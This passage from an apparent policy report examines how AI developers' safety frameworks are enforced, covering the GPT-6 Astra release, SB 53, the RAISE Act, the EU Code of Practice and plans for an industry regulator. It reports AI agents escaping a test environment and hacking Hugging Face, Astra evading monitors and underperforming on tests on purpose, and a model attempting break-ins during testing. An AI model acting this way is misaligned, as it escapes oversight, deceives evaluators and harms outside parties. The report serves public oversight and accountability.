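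OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewarded attempts. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold. The company required stronger isolation from the internet and automated monitoring of the model's activity. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. But some training and testing of GPT-6 Astra continued under the new rules. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, announced the Critical rating four days later, and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

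OpenAI can reply that it was still investigating in August and had set out its safeguards by the time it confirmed the rating. That is a fair reading of the text, but it shows a weakness in the rule. A company that chooses when to confirm a rating can finish its safeguards first and never have to halt. OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework but apparently released Astra under the April 2025 version.

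The safeguards were substantial. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. But the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it sets no passing refusal rate. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected to version 2 on these grounds, arguing that a text with no required level of assurance isn't much of a commitment.

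OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to, and could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. This affects the whole framework, because capability tests work only if the model performs as well as it can. The framework's partial answer is to find a way around the underperformance or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's capabilities.

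On 1 December, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published independent evidence on Astra's abilities in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

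| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78 per cent on this network, with 95 per cent confidence. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start, so success against a defended company would be less certain.

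The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Its test therefore confirms how dangerous the models could be without safeguards, but it provides no evidence about whether OpenAI was right to judge the safeguards good enough for release.

### Anthropic's higher biology threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that this kind of testing would catch a step change in advance.

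Anthropic had rewritten the threshold in May to fit the danger better. The new version describes a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and well-trained young scientists that wants to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. If only the AI models of 2023 existed, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can do the specialist's part, from designing the agent to spreading it.

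Nobody can safely test this by making such a weapon. Evaluators have to test parts of the work, or harmless versions of it, and judge whether a team could put the parts together. NERC had a similar problem with transformers, where engineers extrapolated from measurements at low currents to currents that nobody had tried. Those engineers could at least assume that heating follows known physics between one measurement and the next, but no comparable law describes how a model's abilities in biology grow from one version to the next.

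The cyber results somewhat support Mowshowitz's doubt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so testing Sol on that network would have given little warning of Astra's success. The head of the institute wrote that the institute had expected the network to remain unbeaten for much longer. Biology may advance more gradually because it depends on laboratory work as well as reasoning, but this has not been established.

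Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in the effective computing power behind a model. The company dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large it should be. FERC rejected a safety factor for solar storms on similar grounds. Both decisions are open to the same objection, that uncertainty is itself a reason for a margin.

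The decision on Mythos 5.2 mattered less than the severity of the danger suggests. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic planned to extend existing protections to more uses and advise governments. Its recommendation for the whole industry is much stricter and would probably include security good enough to resist most state-backed hackers, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it alone. Its limited commitments give the company less reason to bias its judgement, but they also mean that a correct warning would have brought only a modest response, much as a worrying heating study under TPL-007 leads only to suggested actions.

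### Checking whether companies comply

The most detailed public review of a company's compliance is one that Anthropic did itself. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, it reported four shortfalls:

- It had finished a round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced the tests of autonomy that the policy named.
- It had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
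- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and nothing in its account suggests otherwise. It deserves credit for publishing them, since no law required it to. But it responded to three of them by changing the rule. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, stopped naming specific tests and dropped the fixed margin. Each change may have been sensible, but a grid company that misses an assessment deadline has committed a violation and can't undo it by moving the deadline.

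Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year, which checks whether it followed the main procedures, not whether its decisions were right. Its employees can also report violations anonymously. OpenAI relies on similar internal reports and on its board committee. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders had no easy way to find out who was assessing those risks.

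### The case for letting developers write the rules

Developers have better reasons than convenience for writing their own rules. They are the first to see what a new model can do, often months before anyone else can use it. Only OpenAI could warn about Astra in August, because the model wasn't yet public. Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI went from its first warning to a release with new safeguards in 27 days, while FERC took twenty months just to approve the main solar-storm standard. Outside rule-makers who relied on a fixed test would have struggled to keep up, since the Zero Energy test took five months to build and the Astra models beat it on their first attempt.

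Anthropic adds that a published framework forces teams inside the company to do safety work that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. The company also hoped its policy would be an example for others. GovAI notes that frameworks like these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

These are strong arguments for letting developers draft the technical parts and revise them often, but much weaker ones for letting a developer decide alone whether its safeguards are sufficient or whether a rival's behaviour excuses it from a promise. A company that can tighten a rule in a month can also loosen it just as fast. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided which safety arguments were adequate. It warns that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be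 very different from another's.

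## Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework. Each law lists the topics a framework must cover and requires the developer to publish and follow it, but lets the developer choose most of the commitments in it. This suits a government that lacks the expertise to write capability thresholds, and it allows the rules to change as quickly as the models do. But it also lets the developer decide how hard its rules will be to obey. The European law limits this freedom more than the American ones do.

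### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. In the opening findings of *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. Each must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. The most important are:

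- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them
- how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- how it protects unreleased models from theft
- how it handles the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around human oversight
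- when and how it updates the framework

The word "approaches" gives developers a lot of discretion. For example, a developer has to describe its approach to outside testing, but the law doesn't require any outside testing.

The law is more specific about which harms count. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The law covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does.

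When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years.

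California's SB 53 doesn't require any official to approve a framework, and it gives nobody an express power to reject one as too weak. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a required document or breaks its commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law doesn't require "any level of sufficiency" in those commitments. The group, which campaigns for stricter rules, argues that a developer could write that it does essentially nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. Publishing such a statement would be embarrassing, but the group seems to read the law correctly.

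An earlier draft of the law would have made it easier to catch developers who broke their own protocols. As the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it in July 2025, the draft required annual outside audits of whether developers followed those protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement.

### Incidents and whistleblowers in California

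A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish anonymous yearly totals, similar to the counts of vulnerable transformers that Popik and colleagues wanted from utilities.

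The law defines an incident narrowly, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was. Harm on the scale of a catastrophe also counts, but the attack didn't cause any. The one remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The escaped agents arguably fit this description, but Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover the attack. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

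The whistleblower rules protect employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it.

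These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation, which answers part of the criticism. But a weaker company framework leaves fewer violations to report. An engineer outside the safety team who sees a serious danger that breaks no rule has much less protection.

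The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. The smallest company that counts as a large developer takes in that much revenue in about 18 hours. The maximum for grid companies is higher and applies to each day a violation continues. A court might count one episode as several violations, but the fine alone is unlikely to deter a company that expects to lose more by delaying a model.

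### New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere. New York has already copied much of the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would amend it. She complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

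The original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version uses California's definition of a covered model instead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that both states require identical frameworks and release reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. This lets a developer write one framework for both states, but it also means that New York, like California, sets no minimum standard.

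New York differs more in who oversees the law. It creates an office with power to write rules inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. This office enforces some of the duties and the state attorney general enforces others, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. The office could perhaps demand more detail than California does, though it's unclear whether its rules could be used to reject a weak threshold. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. New York did not copy California's whistleblower rules, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law.

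Illinois has gone further on auditing. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that the bill requires independent auditors to check whether a developer is following its own safety standards, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it among the three state laws now enacted. An outside auditor can find violations that a developer would rather not disclose, but a developer with weak standards can pass the audit easily.

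### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that don't depend on a developer's own framework. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and applies regardless of the developer's revenue. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

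The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet the Act's duties. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, academics and campaign groups, so companies could influence the text but, unlike grid companies at NERC, could not vote on it. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies in some other way.

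A developer that signs the Code must write a framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It has to define levels of risk, explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if the model's risks are acceptable. That decision must include a safety margin that allows for the limits of the developer's tests and safeguards. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so a developer could choose a small one but would have to defend that choice.

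The developer sends its framework to the Commission's AI Office, along with a detailed report on each model. The Office doesn't approve the framework in advance. But the Commission can demand information, test a model itself, require stronger safeguards if it finds a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. A developer that follows its framework can still break the Act if the framework leaves a systemic risk unaddressed. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent rule for frameworks.

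Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The cybersecurity category doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so it comes closer than California's definition to covering an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report violations of the Act, and developers that sign the Code promise not to retaliate against staff who go to the authorities.

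| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for duties, 2 August 2026 for fines |
| Main overseers | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | European Commission |
| Power to demand a stronger framework | None stated | Unclear, depends on future rules | Yes, through the Act's duty to mitigate risk |
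| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million. The Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months, so it is too early to judge how it will use its powers. It may hesitate to withdraw a popular model, and it has to hire from the same small pool of experts as the companies.

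### Obeying the law with a weaker framework

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any model that could help novices make a known biological weapon until an outside test shows that the model's safeguards block 95 per cent of dangerous requests. A new model could give such help, and its safeguards block 88 per cent. If the developer released the model now, it would break its framework, and California's attorney general could sue.

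But the company can first revise its framework to allow a release once its own safety committee judges the remaining risk acceptable. The committee approves the model, and the company releases it the same week. The safeguards still block 88 per cent of requests, but the company has now followed its framework.

SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the change and a justification "within 30 days". Read literally, this could let the developer release a model under the changed framework before the public learns of the change. A court might reject that reading, because the law also requires developers to publish the framework they are following.

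Other parts of SB 53 make this kind of evasion harder:

- The company must summarise the results of its risk assessments when it releases the model, so it would have trouble hiding the failed test completely.
- It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it wrote that the science of testing had changed, when the real reason was that the model had failed, it could face a penalty. There is an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
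- The attorney general could still sue over a release that came before the change, since nothing in the law makes a new framework retroactive.
- A member of the safety team could report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general even if the company had broken no rule.

These provisions make people more likely to find out about the weaker promise, but none of them requires the company to restore the 95 per cent. Under the EU's rules, the Commission could require better safeguards regardless of what the new framework allowed.

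In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause development. At most, the law would have required Anthropic to publish and explain the change, which it did. There is no sign that the company made the change to avoid liability. Its stated reason, which concerned competitors, would have applied equally without the law.

In the long run, the law may discourage clear promises more than it punishes broken ones. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking a commitment to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, by not publishing them for its Astra models. This is an allegation, not an official finding. The Midas Project could make it only because OpenAI's promise was specific enough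 to check, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next developer to promise less.

Publicity creates the opposite incentive, because customers, employees and governments can see when a developer weakens its framework. The developer may care more about their reaction than about a $1 million fine. Nobody has yet shown which incentive is stronger.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 15 November, as his office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

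The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It says OpenAI had removed safeguards from the experimental models, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped from the test environment, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also states that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses it of withholding details from investigators. No court has ruled on these allegations.

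The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition law covers unlawful and deceptive business conduct, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under it. A nuisance claim depends even less on the framework, because it concerns the danger a company creates for the public. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. SB 53 would punish similar conduct if it involved the framework or catastrophic risk.

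As of early December 2026, there was no known ruling or penalty against a developer under SB 53. The case against OpenAI may show whether older, more general laws cover a danger that a developer's framework left out. But that case began after an attack on another company, and a weak framework might cause no visible harm for years.

### Federal action in 2026

The federal government has no law like SB 53 and has relied mostly on voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give national security agencies early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release. Early access could help agencies prepare for a dangerous model, but developers can decline.

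The government also briefly used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5. These controls can restrict who receives a technology regardless of what the developer's framework permits, so they are much more forceful than a voluntary review. But they exist mainly to keep technology from foreign rivals and provide no standard for judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that it includes protections against models entering systems in unintended ways.

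A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, oversees the accord. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

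The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and the White House posted a list of dates on X. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls on their models. They promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

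AI labs have pledged to hire auditors sooner than California's 2025 draft would have required, since its audits would not have begun until 2030. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The companies will hire the auditors a month before their internal standards are due. If each company writes its own standards, an auditor may find that the company has followed them without judging whether they are adequate.

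The FTC can compel companies to provide evidence. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The subpoenas don't establish that either company did anything wrong. The agency can act against deceptive business practices, so it could in principle treat a false claim about a safety framework as deception.

The government also has its own centre for testing AI models, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Closer ties might help the centre get its warnings to people who can act on them. But the White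 House negotiated the accord with the developers and might not welcome a finding that one of them had fallen short.

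## Proposals for a supervised industry body for frontier AI

Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis in 2024, Christopher Covino, a fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed that the United States apply the power grid's arrangement to AI. An industry body would write and enforce safety standards for AI developers, and a federal agency would approve the standards and request new ones. The body could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an association through which large developers already coordinate on safety.

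Covino's argument was mainly about what Congress might pass. California's SB 1047, in its original form, would have set up a state division to write and enforce standards for developers. Covino thought Republicans and industry lobbyists would block a similar federal proposal. Self-regulation seemed to Covino to have a better chance, because Republicans had sponsored a bill for a non-government body to write cybersecurity standards for water utilities, and the water industry had supported it.

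Covino expected critics to warn of capture and lax standards, and advised them to press for strong oversight, a say for civil society and a supervising agency with technical expertise. The proposal didn't specify who would pay for the body, who would sit on its board or how members would vote. Voting rules can affect what a standard requires. On the grid, the need for two-thirds approval in a ballot is the most likely reason that the heating threshold rose from 15 amperes to 75.

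### The FINRA plans of 2026

The later plans specify more of these details and borrow mostly from finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Every firm must belong to it, industry fees fund its budget of about $1.3 billion, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Lawyers call such a body a supervised self-regulatory organisation, and NERC is another example.

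In April, Thomas (2026), then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a supervised industry body for AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Thomas argues that a careful developer loses ground to its rivals, and that rules binding every developer would prevent this. Anthropic also cited the risk of losing ground when it withdrew its promise to pause. Such rules could also change quickly. At FINRA, minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

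In June the government used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, which gave developers another reason to want settled rules. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reported that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release, with no established procedure to follow. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners.

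Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published the same month, calls its version a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, and lists NERC first among the existing bodies it would be modelled on. Industry would fund it, and its board would combine independent directors with company representatives. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it.

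Until the FARO had standards of its own, each developer would follow its own framework, and an outside auditor would check its compliance once a year. The company could fix problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Google proposes no public summary, so the public might never learn whether a company had passed, though there are good reasons to keep security flaws secret. The FARO would cover only national-security risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define which AI problems count by proposing this limit.

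On 14 July Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put more weight on testing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a standards body to check the most capable models for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. The body would eventually write tests that developers had not seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

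At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Taken literally, that is a maximum, so a company could meet Hassabis's request by handing over its model the day before release. Review would become compulsory once the tests had proved effective, but Hassabis does not say who would decide whether they had. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules.

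Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The story, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), describes an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Wall Street firms and AI companies would both help set its safety standards. Including Wall Street could provide a useful balance, since banks worry about AI-assisted hacking and have less reason than developers to want lenient rules. It was unclear who would fund the regulator, what tests it would require and what the SEC would do. In September, Gadinis's *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) described the regulator in the Treasury plan as reporting to a Treasury official instead.

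The idea had unusually broad support. Kahn reports praise from the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI, from Elon Musk, and from David Sacks, a Trump adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation. Hassabis told Axios that the body should ideally be running before the end of 2026. No such body was known to be operating by early December.

### Thomas's detailed design

Thomas returned to the subject in July with the most detailed of these plans. In April every member company had a seat on the board. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, has the companies elect a smaller number of industry governors, because a board with a seat for each company would be too large and would give single firms more power to push rules that suit them. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. (FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.)

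Technical staff would draft the rules with engineers on loan from the companies, much as on a NERC drafting team, and the board would approve them. A separate enforcement staff would audit developers from the choice of training data onwards. Models would have to pass safety tests even if a company used them only internally. A company that disputed a finding could eventually appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

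Thomas would require a candidate for an independent seat to win a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. The aim is to find people whom the industry respects, but on a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block a candidate whom all twelve independents supported. Companies could therefore keep their toughest critics off the board, although they could not choose the independent governors on their own.

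In July, Thomas also replaced the lab fees proposed in April with a charge on providers of computing power, who would pass it on to their customers. This should make the body less dependent on any one lab and help it pay engineers the salary of roughly $1 million a year that Thomas thinks they would require. But Google sells computing power as well as building models, so it would be both a large contributor and a voting member.

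Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Thomas argues that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules or test an American model's hacking capabilities. Companies that deploy models with freely downloadable weights would answer to the supervisor, which could keep a register of those that had passed its tests.

| | Covino | Thomas (July) | Google | Hassabis | Treasury plan |
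|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | AI developers | Developers of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, until a capability test replaces that figure | Much the same | Developers whose models reach the body's own benchmarks | Not reported |
| Funding | Not specified | A charge on computing providers | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Board | Not specified | Independent majority plus elected industry governors | Independent and industry directors | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Not reported |
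| Who drafts | The industry body | The body's staff, with engineers on loan | The body, working with federal experts | The body, at first in consultation with developers | Wall Street and AI companies both take part |
| Who can overrule | A federal agency | A supervisor that can also write rules | A federal agency | Federal oversight, with powers unspecified | Reportedly the SEC |
| Who enforces | The industry body | The body, and the supervisor directly | The body, through outside auditors | Not specified | Unclear |

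Under Hassabis's plan, the body would decide which models count as frontier models. Thomas would have the supervisor set the membership threshold, because existing members have an incentive to set it in their own favor.

### Asking for a better rule, or writing one

Thomas contrasts FERC, which can demand a better standard from NERC but cannot write one, with the SEC, which can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the bodies it supervises. The SEC can therefore correct a bad clause itself.

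This difference can cause long delays. After FERC objected to the clause that let companies extend their own repair deadlines, sixteen months passed before it could approve a corrected standard. A supervisor with the SEC's powers could itself have changed the clause after public notice. But that power helps less when the supervisor doesn't know what to write instead. FERC doubted the 75-ampere threshold enough to order more research, but it had not settled on a better number.

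Thomas would let the AI supervisor request a rule on a particular topic by a deadline set in law, and impose its own if the industry body did not respond adequately. Without the threat of an imposed rule, Thomas argues, the body's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. Companies would presumably rather write a strict rule themselves than have the supervisor write one.

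Constitutional law gives another reason to let the government supervisor edit the industry body's rules. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body's rules can't bind anyone until the government approves them, and some courts have indicated that the supervisor must also be able to change them.

Giving a supervisor the power to rewrite any rule risks giving the White House that power too. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of nearly all independent agencies at will. Thomas's proposal would limit the supervisor's edits to topics named in the statute, require public comment and stated reasons, and let courts review disputes. Only the board could remove its own members. These protections would make it harder for a supervisor to weaken a good rule, but they would also slow it down when a rule needed fixing.

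### The case for standards written by government

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations asked the Senate for a law under which "the government, not AI companies" sets binding safety standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also want mandatory independent audits and the right of states to pass stricter laws. The signatories come from more than one political camp and include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies.

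The letter says that AI agents had escaped human oversight and broken into other systems that summer, that companies had not been fully open about it, and that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether companies were keeping their own promises. A supervised industry body would address part of this complaint, because its rules would bind every developer and a public agency would have to approve them. But whoever writes the first draft chooses the threshold and the test, and anyone who disagrees then has to show why those choices are wrong. FERC's approval of NERC's numbers shows how hard that can be when most of the relevant engineers work for the industry.

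Opponents also cite the record of finance. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, titled its critique *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding with the credit-rating system before the 2008 crisis, when companies that issued securities paid for their ratings. It would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not fund the people who define what counts as safe.

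FINRA has been accused of leniency. Kahn cites a former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of millions of dollars than to comply fully. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. A consultancy that advises securities litigation firms found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label.

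Thomas replies that FINRA has thousands of members, while an AI body would have perhaps a dozen, which the public and the supervisor could watch much more closely. Violations would be easier to detect but harder to punish, because a leading AI developer, unlike one of FINRA's thousands of brokerages, would be a major member that helps fund the body and may be important to the government. Thomas concedes that each member would have great political influence, and wants strong whistleblower protections and a supervisor willing to intervene.

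Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the government to hold the power directly. Axios reports that he called for an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published in November, also calls for power to block risky training. Such an agency could set a standard without the industry's votes and stop a release without waiting for a private board. Anthropic would gain if the agency restrained its less careful rivals, but it would have to follow the same rules.

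Thomas argues against direct regulation on the grounds that Congress does not pay civil servants $1 million a year or exempt a single agency from the usual rulemaking procedures. Britain's experience weakens his point about expertise, because a government institute built the Zero Energy test. The American record is less encouraging. Kahn reports that the head of the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. If past work for a developer rules people out, the government will struggle to find experts.

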